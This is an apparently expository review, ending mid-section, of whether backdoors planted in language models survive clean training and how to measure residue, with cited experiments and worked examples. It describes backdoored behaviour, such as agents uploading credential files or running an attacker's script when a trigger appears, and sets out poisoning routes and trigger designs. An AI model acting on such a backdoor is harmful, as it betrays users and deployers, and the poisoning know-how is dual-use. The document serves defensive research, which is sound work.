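# Whether backdoors survive clean training, and how to measure what remains

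## Backdoors, clean training and the ideas needed to follow the evidence

A backdoor is behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the images in a training set and changed their labels. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the class the attackers had chosen.

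Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can pick up backdoors too. Unlike most image classifiers, they go through several rounds of training, often by different developers. A backdoor from one round may survive the next, which matters to companies that build on someone else's model.

### One example, and three ways in

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, use a simple backdoor whose trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, is meant to make the model produce gibberish. Their poisons, which are training examples made to teach the model a backdoor, are documents containing up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens (words or fragments of words) drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A model with this backdoor continues a passage about drug dosages sensibly,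 but produces gibberish if the trigger is added to the end of the passage. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the work, suggests that someone could hide the trigger in web pages to make models useless whenever they retrieve those pages.

Other backdoors do more harm, such as another design from Souly and colleagues in which the trigger makes a model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. A trigger can also be a grammatical pattern, a writing style or a mention of events after a certain date, all of which are much harder to guess than a fixed string.

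The gibberish backdoor enters through pretraining data, most of which developers collect from the public web. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) names two cheap ways to tamper with this data. An attacker can change a web page after a dataset's makers list it but before anyone downloads it, or edit a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through fine-tuning data. These datasets are far smaller and developers choose them with more care, but outside contractors often write them, and one of those contractors could be an attacker. Attackers could corrupt the human ratings used in later training in the same way.

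In the last route, an attacker trains a backdoor into a model and uploads the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, to a public repository, without touching the victim's data. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, point out that people who download such models usually can't audit them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that anyone with access to the weights can edit them directly, so the attacker may not even need poisoned training data.

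Whatever the route, the attacker wants the model to behave normally on clean inputs and misbehave when the trigger appears. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses this as a training objective with two terms, a loss (a measure of error) on clean examples and a loss on poisoned ones. A weight λ sets how strongly the backdoor takes hold. The clean term keeps the model normal when the trigger is absent. Without it, the gibberish would also appear in responses to clean inputs, and somebody would notice.

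### Where clean training happens

Clean continuation training is further training on data without poisoned examples. The amount that follows the poisoning depends on where in the training sequence those examples appeared.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one family of open models. Their pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage follows, with 100 billion tokens that contain a higher share of mathematics, code and instructions. The models then train on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents.

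Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on prompts paired with good responses, so it learns to answer a prompt rather than continue it. Preference training then uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains the model directly on these pairs. The older approach first fits a separate reward model to human judgements, then trains the language model to earn higher scores from it.

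In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. One popular version, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. According to Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), supervised fine-tuning first teaches form, preference training then teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a checkable rule then teaches judgment.

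If poison enters halfway through a pretraining run of Olmo's size, almost three trillion tokens of clean text follow, and then all the later training stages. If it enters in the supervised fine-tuning data, only preference training and reinforcement learning follow. If the backdoor is already in downloaded weights, the only clean training left is whatever the new owner does, perhaps on a few thousand examples of customer-service dialogue. Cui and colleagues assume an owner like this, who fine-tunes for private purposes and doesn't know about the backdoor. The attacker has no control over what the owner does.

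None of these stages has to be designed to remove the backdoor. Clean data normally doesn't contain the trigger, so no example corrects the model's response to it, and the backdoor can disappear only as a side effect of training on other inputs.

### What there is to find out, and who is looking

The usual way to test whether a trigger still works after clean training is to measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, though this rate is easy to misread. Persistence is how much of the rate remains after a stated amount of clean continuation training.

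When a trigger stops working, the backdoor may be gone, or the model may still contain residue, which is any trace of the backdoor in its weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). A model with residue could pass every trigger test and still be easier to corrupt again than a model that was never trained on poisoned data.

Another problem is finding a working trigger, or residue, without knowing what the trigger is. The difficulty depends greatly on who is looking. A researcher who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, has the poisoned examples, and can train a second model on the same data without them for comparison. An assessor who must decide whether a model is safe to use usually has none of this.

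There are positions in between. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, distinguish defenders who know all the triggers, know one, can only guess, or have no trigger information. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, assume someone who has the weights of a fine-tuned model and of the model it started from, but none of the fine-tuning data. This is realistic for an assessor of open models, though an assessor whose supplier has not published the starting model is worse off.

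### Four weights and a backdoor

Much of the evidence on residue concerns the geometry of a model's weights. The weights form matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a two-by-two matrix is enough to show the ideas.

In this example, the matrix takes two inputs. The first is 1 when there is ordinary text, and the second is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The matrix produces two scores, one for a sensible continuation and one for gibberish, and the higher score determines the output. Each score is the sum of the two inputs, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to that score.

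| Model | Text → sensible | Trigger → sensible | Text → gibberish | Trigger → gibberish | Scores with trigger (sensible, gibberish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| After poisoning | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0, 2 |
| After poisoning, then clean training | 5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 |
| Clean training only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 0 |

Training moves from one row to the next by gradient steps. The gradient tells us how fast the loss would rise if we increased each weight slightly. A gradient step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient: new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

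Suppose a poison has both inputs at 1 and desired scores of 0 for sensible and 2 for gibberish. The starting model gives 2 and 0, so the first score is 2 too high and the second is 2 too low. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is the error in its score times its input. That gives 2 and 2 for the weights into "sensible" and −2 and −2 for those into "gibberish". A step with η = 0.5 changes the four weights, in the table's order, to 1, −1, 1 and 1. The poison now gets the scores the attacker wanted, but the step has also damaged normal behaviour, because ordinary text without the trigger now scores 1 for both. Training on clean examples as well repairs this, and after repeated steps on both kinds of example the weights settle at the values in the second row.

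We now train the model only on clean text, with a new task that calls for a sensible score of 5. The trigger input is always 0. The gradient for a weight is an error times an input, so both trigger weights have a gradient of exactly zero and do not change. The trigger still stops working, because the sensible score has grown enough to beat the gibberish score 3 to 2 when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is therefore zero, even though both of the attacker's weights are intact. These weights are a simple example of residue, which also shows in the activations, since the trigger still produces a gibberish score of 2 where a never-poisoned model gives 0.

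Real models have no input reserved for the trigger. The same weights process many patterns, so gradients from clean data can change the weights a backdoor relies on and, as Cui and colleagues put it, dilute or overwrite the link between trigger and response. Experiments are needed to determine how far this happens.

### Directions, singular values and adapters

The toy model's four weights are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and training moves that point. A direction in this weight space is a way of changing the weights in fixed proportions. The backdoor in the table lies along the direction that lowers "trigger → sensible" and raises "trigger → gibberish" by equal amounts, leaving the other two weights unchanged. A subspace is the set of all changes that can be made by combining a chosen set of directions. In a model with billions of weights, a subspace of a few dozen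 directions is a very small part of the weight space.

An assessor who has both models can subtract the starting weights from the final ones to get the weight difference. Multiplying this difference by an input gives the change that training made to that layer's output. For the poisoned model in the second row, the difference is zero for both text weights, −2 for "trigger → sensible" and 2 for "trigger → gibberish".

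The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has the form σuvᵀ, where v is its input direction, u is the direction of its output, and σ, the singular value, is its size. The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with a size above zero.

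The poisoned model's weight difference has rank one, so it has a single piece, of size 2.83. Its input direction is (0, 1), which is the trigger alone, and its output direction is (−0.71, 0.71), which points away from sense and towards gibberish. The decomposition therefore reveals the backdoor without any triggered text. Zhong and Raghunathan base their method on the claim that the largest pieces of a real weight difference also correspond to newly acquired behaviour.

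The third row of the table shows why this can be difficult. In that row, the weight difference also includes changes for the clean task. Its largest piece has size 3.81 and input direction (0.74, −0.68), which is a blend of ordinary text and trigger. The decomposition sorts changes by size, regardless of their purpose.

Some models come with a weight difference that has low rank by construction. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a way to fine-tune large models by training far fewer parameters. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, which together form a LoRA adapter. The layer then computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins,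 and the owner can add BA to W permanently at the end.

The toy backdoor fits in an adapter of rank one, with B as the column (−2, 2) and A as the row (0, 1). People share adapters as small separate files, so a shared adapter can contain a backdoor. A defender can also edit the adapter directly by removing the part of its output that lies along a suspect direction, which is called projecting out that direction. Here, projecting out (−0.71, 0.71) removes all of the adapter's output.

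### Subspace fragility

If a backdoor, or its residue, depends on a few directions, a small change along them might switch it off or bring it back. Subspace fragility is a name for this property, but the field has no agreed formula for it. The closest existing measures concern different things. Fu and Gao track how much of an adapter's response to the trigger remains after a projection. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) studies unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model. It compares how strongly an edit affects the weights responsible for what the model should forget with how strongly it affects those responsible for what it should keep. *Skin-Deep* (2026) examines an unaltered model's activations for signs that its refusals will break easily. Scores on these measures can't be converted into one another.

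Fragility here means the degree to which a small change along a few weight directions removes or restores a backdoor. In the third row of the table, moving each trigger weight by just over 0.5 along the backdoor direction makes gibberish win again. The model in the fourth row, which had only clean training, needs a change of just over 2.5 in each weight, five times as far. Clean training also moved a weight by 3 without changing the backdoor's own weights, so how far a model's weights have moved is a poor guide to what has happened to its backdoor. Any report of fragility therefore has to include the directions and size of the change, and preferably the effect of an equally large change in random directions, since a large enough change in any direction will break something.

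## Setting up a persistence test and choosing what to count

In a persistence test, a researcher plants a known backdoor, trains the model on clean data and measures how often the trigger still works. The same backdoor can appear removed or intact depending on the clean data, the length of training and the rule for counting a success, so these choices need as much attention as the result.

### The procedure and its choices

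In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly complete version of the test on software-engineering agents, which are language models that fix code by issuing commands on a computer. Their trigger is a code comment containing the words TEST MODE. When the agent reads this comment, the backdoor makes it upload a credentials file to the attacker's server.

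Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair share the same history of code and commands, but one contains the trigger and ends with the upload, while the other ends with the agent's normal next step. Because the trigger is the only difference between the histories, the model is unlikely to link the upload to some other feature of the poisoned examples. They also used different coding tasks for planting, clean training and testing. If the tasks overlapped, the clean data could teach the model the right response to a test input, and the attack success rate (ASR) would fall even if the backdoor was otherwise unchanged.

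The next step is to confirm that the backdoor works before clean training begins. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, required an ASR above 95% from each of their backdoored text classifiers. Getting a backdoor to work can be difficult because it depends on the learning rate. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a range of rates on an agent with 8 billion parameters and found none that suited all seven of its set-ups. Rates that were too low did not reliably install the backdoor, and rates that were too high reduced the agent's ordinary ability. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisons to pass 80% ASR at their highest learning rate and 90 poisons at a rate sixteen times lower. Two backdoors that start at different strengths may differ after clean training for that reason alone.

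Clean training involves the most choices, beginning with which data to use. After 3,000 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter agent in Zhan and colleagues' test had an ASR of 20%. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered it only to 17%. From a checkpoint near that point, 800 more steps on the old data left it at 16%, while 3,100 steps on new data lowered it to 2%. The new data may not explain the whole drop, since that run was almost four times as long and used failed attempts at coding tasks instead of successful ones. Still, a tester who used only the original data would have reported a stable backdoor.

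Some clean data directly contradicts the backdoor's behavior. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, and training on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced its attack success rate to below 30%. Such data suits a test of deliberate removal, but it doesn't represent well the training that an owner would do without knowing what the backdoor does.

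The learning rate and the number of steps should be considered together. Adam-family optimizers, which are standard for language models, move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives a crude limit on how far a weight can move. Zhan and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning used 3,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which gives 0.15. Their reinforcement learning used 150 steps at no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a product about 2,000 times smaller. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, ASR fell from 100% to 20% during fine-tuning and stayed at 20% during reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning removes less of a backdoor, because the weights could move much less during that stage.

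The tester must also choose between training all the weights and training a LoRA adapter. Luong and Chen compared the two on a LLaMA model with the trigger "mn". After clean training on film reviews, ASR was 34% with full training and 100% with LoRA. But on customer reviews and a grammar test, full training also left ASR at or just below 100%, so testing on film reviews alone would have overstated how well full training removes the backdoor.

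Finally, a never-poisoned control should get the same clean training and the same tests. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's script. Their never-poisoned models never did so, with or without the trigger, which ties the behaviour to the poisoning. Controls don't always score zero. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their trigger is a physical object, such as a cup, placed in the scene. With the object present, never-poisoned models failed the instructed task in 4% to 56% of trials, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Counting every failure as a successful attack can therefore give a model with no backdoor a success rate of 56%.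 The same control also provides the baseline for relearning tests, which compare how fast a backdoor returns.

### Four rates

Let x₁ to xₙ be clean test inputs, t the trigger and t′ a similar string that is not the trigger. Let B be 1 when the model's output shows the backdoor behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let Q be 1 when the model does its ordinary task correctly and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Value for an effective, well-hidden backdoor |
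|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | (1/n) Σ B(xᵢ + t) | Near 1 |
| False trigger rate (FTR) | (1/n) Σ B(xᵢ) | Near 0 |
| Near-trigger accuracy | 1 − (1/n) Σ B(xᵢ + t′) | Near 1 |
| Clean accuracy | (1/n) Σ Q(xᵢ) | About the same as the control's |

ASR means little without the false trigger rate, because an agent that uploads credentials whatever it reads has an ASR of 100% but no backdoor. Zhan and colleagues produced two similar models while testing variants of their method. These models showed the malicious behaviour on 99% and 87% of clean inputs.

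Near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, the trigger is three Latin-looking words, and near-triggers are similar to it. Poisoning late in pretraining made one model respond to some near-triggers as well. Clean training quickly corrected this, which ASR alone would not have revealed. ASR itself fell slowly, so for a time the backdoor was weaker but also harder to set off by accident.

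"Clean accuracy" has two meanings in this literature. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of clean inputs on which the backdoor behaviour does not appear, which is 1 − FTR. Luong and Chen use it for performance on the ordinary task. The table uses the second meaning, because a loss of ordinary skill can look like a loss of the backdoor.

### Why one endpoint is not enough

Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the ASR after later fine-tuning divided by the ASR at planting. This ratio helps compare backdoors of different initial strength, but it doesn't show how strong they were. A fall from 100% to 50% and a fall from 20% to 10% both give 0.5, though the first backdoor is still five times as likely to work. Reports should therefore give both rates alongside the ratio.

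A ratio also depends on when the tester stops. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor using three schedules of poisoned examples, and each version reached an ASR of almost 100%. During clean training, one version faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. With only three curves, they draw no conclusion about which feature of the schedule was responsible, but they suggest that a single number may not capture persistence.

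Suppose backdoor A falls to 50% after 500 steps and 40% after 3,000, while backdoor B falls to 80% and then 20%. B is the greater danger if the model's owner plans a short fine-tune, but A is if the owner plans a long one. Measuring at only one of these points would give the wrong ranking for the other plan.

ASR can also fluctuate during training, as Zhan and colleagues saw in supervised fine-tuning, so a single checkpoint could catch a temporary low. Checkpoints work best when they are close together early and further apart later, say at 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps, because much of the drop in ASR may come early. At each checkpoint, the tester should record all four rates for both the poisoned model and the control.

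### How many trials, and how many tries

Zhan and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 100 inputs with the trigger and 100 without it. They saw no false triggers after the main rounds of clean training. If the true rate is p and the inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.03 and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 0.05. A test of 100 inputs would therefore miss a 3% false trigger rate about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, 3% is roughly the highest rate consistent with seeing no cases in 100 inputs. The same limit applies to an ASR of zero. In general the limit is about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no cases.

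Repeating a test on the same inputs provides little evidence about other inputs. During the additional clean training, Zhan and colleagues ran 70 evaluations and again saw no false triggers, but all 7,000 results came from the same 100 clean inputs.

Small samples also make comparisons less certain. In one of their settings, ASR in the 30-billion-parameter agent rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, or six more successes in 100. If the two measurements came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Both checkpoints received the same inputs, so comparing their results input by input would be a more sensitive test.

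Differences between training runs are a separate source of error, and testing one run on more inputs doesn't reveal them. Hu and colleagues trained each main poisoned model three times with different random seeds. For their largest model and a trigger made of rare characters, the average success rate after all clean training was 10.5%. One of the three runs scored 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged less than 6%.

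Hu and colleagues report their rates as Pass@32. They let the agent respond to each prompt 32 times and count the prompt as a success if at least one response contains the malicious command. They argue that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs it to work only once. If every sample has the same independent chance p of success, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01 and k = 32, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%. A backdoor that looks almost gone when each prompt is sampled once can therefore succeed on more than a quarter of prompts when each is sampled 32 times.

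The formula does not work in reverse, because the backdoor may work more often on some prompts than on others. An average rate of 1% could also mean that the backdoor always works on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, in which case Pass@32 is 1% as well. A single-sample rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a Pass@32 anywhere from 1% to 27%, so a report should give both figures. The control, which runs the same tasks without the trigger, needs the same number of tries. In Hu and colleagues' run with the fewest poisons, Pass@32 was 1.4%, which could mean as few as one malicious response in about 2,300. That result is evidence of a backdoor only because the control gave 0%.

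Zhan and colleagues generated one response per input with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This makes results repeatable but can hide a weakened backdoor. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, sense scored 3 and gibberish 2 after clean training, so greedy decoding always picks sense and gives an ASR of zero. A model that samples would choose each output with probability proportional to eˢ, where s is its score, and would produce gibberish 27% of the time. The never-poisoned model, with scores of 5 and 0, would do so less than 1% of the time.

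### Scoring the wording instead of the behaviour

Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer every triggered request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The easiest way to score it is to search for that exact text, but this misses refusals worded differently, such as "We are sorry. We cannot help with that."

Whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts only exact matches or any refusal can decide whether a remedy seems to work. Switching off 32 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, lowered the exact-match ASR of a backdoored Llama-2 model from nearly 100% to about 65%. When any refusal counted, the rate was still about 99%. In 58 of 256 outputs, the model still refused but had changed its wording to some version of "We are sorry".

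Another remedy subtracts a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's activations. By exact match it cut ASR by 95% in Llama-2. A stricter score asks how far the trigger still spoils the answers:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger ÷ share expected without a backdoor).

At the best setting, 30.5% of triggered requests got a good answer, against an expected 65.6%. This gives a behavioural ASR of 54%, a reduction of 46%, which is less than half the reduction suggested by exact matching. For a Qwen2.5 model, the reduction was 75% by exact matching but only 28% by behavioural ASR. Exact matching also led to the wrong choice of layer in Llama-2. It favoured layer 20, but the same subtraction at layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers.

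These remedies edit a model directly, but clean training can also change a model's phrasing, and an exact-match scorer would record that change as recovery. The stricter score is flawed too, because it also counts bad answers caused by damage from the remedy. Reporting refusals and answer quality separately is safer.

Scoring can also be too generous. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, an earlier attack made the robot fail its instructed task in 94.2% of triggered trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%, so the failure rate alone would overstate the attacker's control. For agents, Zhan and colleagues count only a real command with the right file and address, not a mention of the upload in the agent's prose. Hu and colleagues accept small variations in the command, then use another language model to assess whether the variants would run. It classified 98.5%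 as runnable for one trigger and 93.7% for the other.

### Testing before the model knows the format

Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and tested the models with prompts in the finished agent's chat format. ASR was low at the end of pretraining, but after clean supervised fine-tuning it reached 92% for their most effective backdoor, whose trigger is a file path containing the word "anthropic". Their explanation is that the model had already learned the backdoor during pretraining but could not show it in the chat format until it had learned that format. A low score at the end of pretraining therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. It is also useless as a baseline for persistence, because dividing the later score by it would give a ratio far above 1.

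Some backdoors have no measurable effect until later training. Souly and colleagues point out that a freshly pretrained model will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger because it has not yet learned to refuse, so a backdoor that switches off refusals can't be measured at that stage. In their pretraining experiments, they instead used gibberish and a switch to German as the triggered behaviours, since both are abnormal at every stage. If the behaviour being studied can only be measured after later training, the baseline should come from the first checkpoint at which the test makes sense.

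The position of the trigger can matter as much as the format. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent had an ASR of 20% when the trigger appeared at a random eligible point in its work, but 2% when it appeared at the first such point. Someone who tested only the first position might have concluded that the backdoor was nearly gone.

### Mistaking lost skill for a lost backdoor

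Many backdoors require the model to do something difficult. If clean training makes the model less capable overall, the triggered success rate falls even when the link between trigger and behaviour is intact. Huang and colleagues report figures that allow a rough correction for this. Their backdoored robot controller puts the trigger object on a plate instead of following its instruction. They trained it on clean data for up to 5,000 steps and, at each stage, ran 500 simulated trials with the trigger and 500 without it.

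The table's last column shows the triggered success we would expect if clean training had only reduced skill, and by the same proportion on both tasks. After 5,000 steps, for example, it is 86.4 × 90.2 ÷ 95.2 = 81.9.

| Clean training | Clean success (%) | Triggered success (%) | Triggered success expected from lost skill alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6 | 77.4 | 85.9 |
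| 5,000 steps | 90.2 | 73.4 | 81.9 |

Triggered success fell by 13.0 points, and lost skill accounts for 4.5 of them, or about a third. Lost skill explains only half a point of the nine-point fall in the first 1,000 steps. Repeating the calculation from the 1,000-step figures, it explains 3.6 of the 4.0 points lost over the next 4,000 steps. Early training seems to have weakened the backdoor itself, while later training seems mostly to have made the robot worse at its job. With 500 trials, each rate has a margin of error of roughly two to four points, so the late split is much less certain than the early one.

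The correction also assumes that lost skill affects both tasks equally. Triggered success fell by 15% of its starting value and clean success by 5%, so lost skill could explain the whole fall in triggered success only if the attacker's task were about three times as sensitive to it as the clean task. This is possible if the attacker's task requires more precise movements. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the fall to generally worse object handling.

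They also found that blurring the camera images, without changing the weights, brought clean success to 91.0% and triggered success to 72.6%, almost the same as after 5,000 steps of training. The blur may have hidden the trigger as well as hampering the robot, but it left the backdoor in the weights untouched. This is a reason for caution in treating a similar fall after training as evidence that the backdoor has weakened. A more direct check would be to train a never-poisoned robot to do the attacker's task on an open instruction, then give it the same clean training. Any fall in its success at that task would be lost skill, since it has no backdoor.

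## What clean training does to backdoors planted in pretraining

To test a backdoor planted in pretraining, researchers usually have to train a language model from scratch on poisoned text. This is expensive, so there are few such experiments. Some of the backdoors survived later training almost intact, while others had no measurable success afterward. A success rate of zero after later training is hard to interpret, because the model may never have learned the backdoor.

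### Four attacks on a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after it becomes a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). They argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the data in practice, since someone who edits Wikipedia at the right moments could control up to 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model.

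The poisons were conversations between a user and an assistant, written in the formats of five existing chatbots. None of these formats matched the finished models' format, because a real attacker wouldn't know it.

Three of the four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. It made the model favour a chosen product or a false claim whoever was asking.

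The gibberish backdoor survived best. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, meaning roughly that a second language model gave the average token a probability below 1%. After all clean training, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of test prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from never-poisoned ones. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in all but the smallest model it leaked more of the prompt than a hand-written attack leaked from a never-poisoned model, measured by the best of up to ten responses. The bias towards chosen products and false claims also lasted.

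The backdoor for harmful requests had no measurable success after clean training, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain that their models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there was no working backdoor to remove. The trigger still often made the models' answers break down into nonsense. Their 2024 preprint, which has the same title, had concluded that safety training overwrote the backdoor, and the published version withdrew that explanation. Anyone who cites this result as a case of clean training removing a backdoor is relying on the preprint.

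Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor with less poison. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. They call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after clean training, and for most attacks they give sample outputs only from before that training. The results therefore show that a backdoor survived, but not what fraction of its attack success rate (ASR) remained.

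### 250 documents

Every model in that experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The effect could have depended on either the share or the number. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the gibberish backdoor, each run contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. With three runs per setting, they trained 72 models.

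They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test passages, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. With 100 poisons, no model learned the backdoor reliably. With 250, all of them did, although those poisons made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. In Anthropic's published curves for 250 poisons, the 600-million-parameter model ended with a rise of about 240, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models with rises of more than 400. With 500 poisons, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

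Comparing a small model with a large one mixes the effect of more clean text with the effect of model size, because larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues separated the two by training each of the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned examples each time.

The results also fit those of Zhang and colleagues reasonably well. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and the lowest effective amount in their experiment was between 100,000 and 1 million.

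None of the 72 models had a clean phase after the poisoning, so they give only indirect evidence about persistence. With 250 poisons in 260 billion tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model saw about a billion tokens of other text between poisons. If it had forgotten each poison in between, the backdoor could not have built up. In the smaller models, going from half to double the usual amount of text made the gaps four times as long without noticeably delaying the backdoor. Forgetting must therefore have been slow compared with learning, at least for gibberish.

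### Clean pretraining after the last poison

For a direct test, Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Its developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so anyone can resume the original run partway through and add poisons. The backdoor this time was a switch from English to German. To make a poison, the researchers inserted the trigger into an ordinary 2,048-token sequence and translated the next 300 tokens into German.

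They started from a checkpoint 1,000 steps before the end of Pythia's 143,000-step training run and trained it on five fully poisoned batches (5,120 sequences). They then trained it on clean batches to the end of the original schedule, about 2 billion more tokens. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps.

In a logarithmic decline like this one, each doubling of clean training lowers ASR by the same number of percentage points. If ASR dropped by 5 points between steps 100 and 200, for example, it would drop another 5 by step 400 and 5 more by step 800. A developer who extended the early drop in a straight line would expect the backdoor to disappear much sooner than it would. The decline can't stay logarithmic forever, because ASR would eventually fall below zero, but 1,000 steps were not enough to show where the curve bends.

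This clean training was also gentle, because it used the lowest learning rate in Pythia's schedule and so moved the weights slowly. Clean training at an earlier stage of pretraining might have weakened the backdoor faster. Near-trigger accuracy recovered during the low-rate training, and Souly and colleagues note that this recovery favours an attacker whose poisoned data appears early in pretraining.

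How poisoned data is distributed across batches also affects how quickly a backdoor fades. The previous section described three backdoors that started at the same ASR but faded at different speeds. They came from runs that began halfway through Pythia's training and differed only in how often a poisoned batch appeared and what share of it was poison. An assessor can therefore infer little from a high ASR at planting about how long the backdoor will last.

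### A clean dataset aimed at the backdoor

Souly and colleagues next simulated alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably, by fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received general instruction training on 52,000 examples.

Like the similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the previous section, this one used data that directly contradicts the backdoor, so it provides little evidence about the effect of ordinary post-training. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training.

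The simulation is a fair model of one important case, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Ordinary safety training counteracts this kind of backdoor because the training data contains many harmful requests followed by refusals. Normal training data contains little that would counteract a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish or run an attacker's script.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

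Hu and colleagues came closest to reproducing the full training of a modern agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs of responses, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address.

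They compared two ways of writing the poisons. A demonstration is a transcript in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration is an ordinary-looking document, such as a note attached to a code change, which states that the trigger calls for the command. They also compared two triggers, a string of ten rare punctuation marks and any file path containing the word "anthropic".

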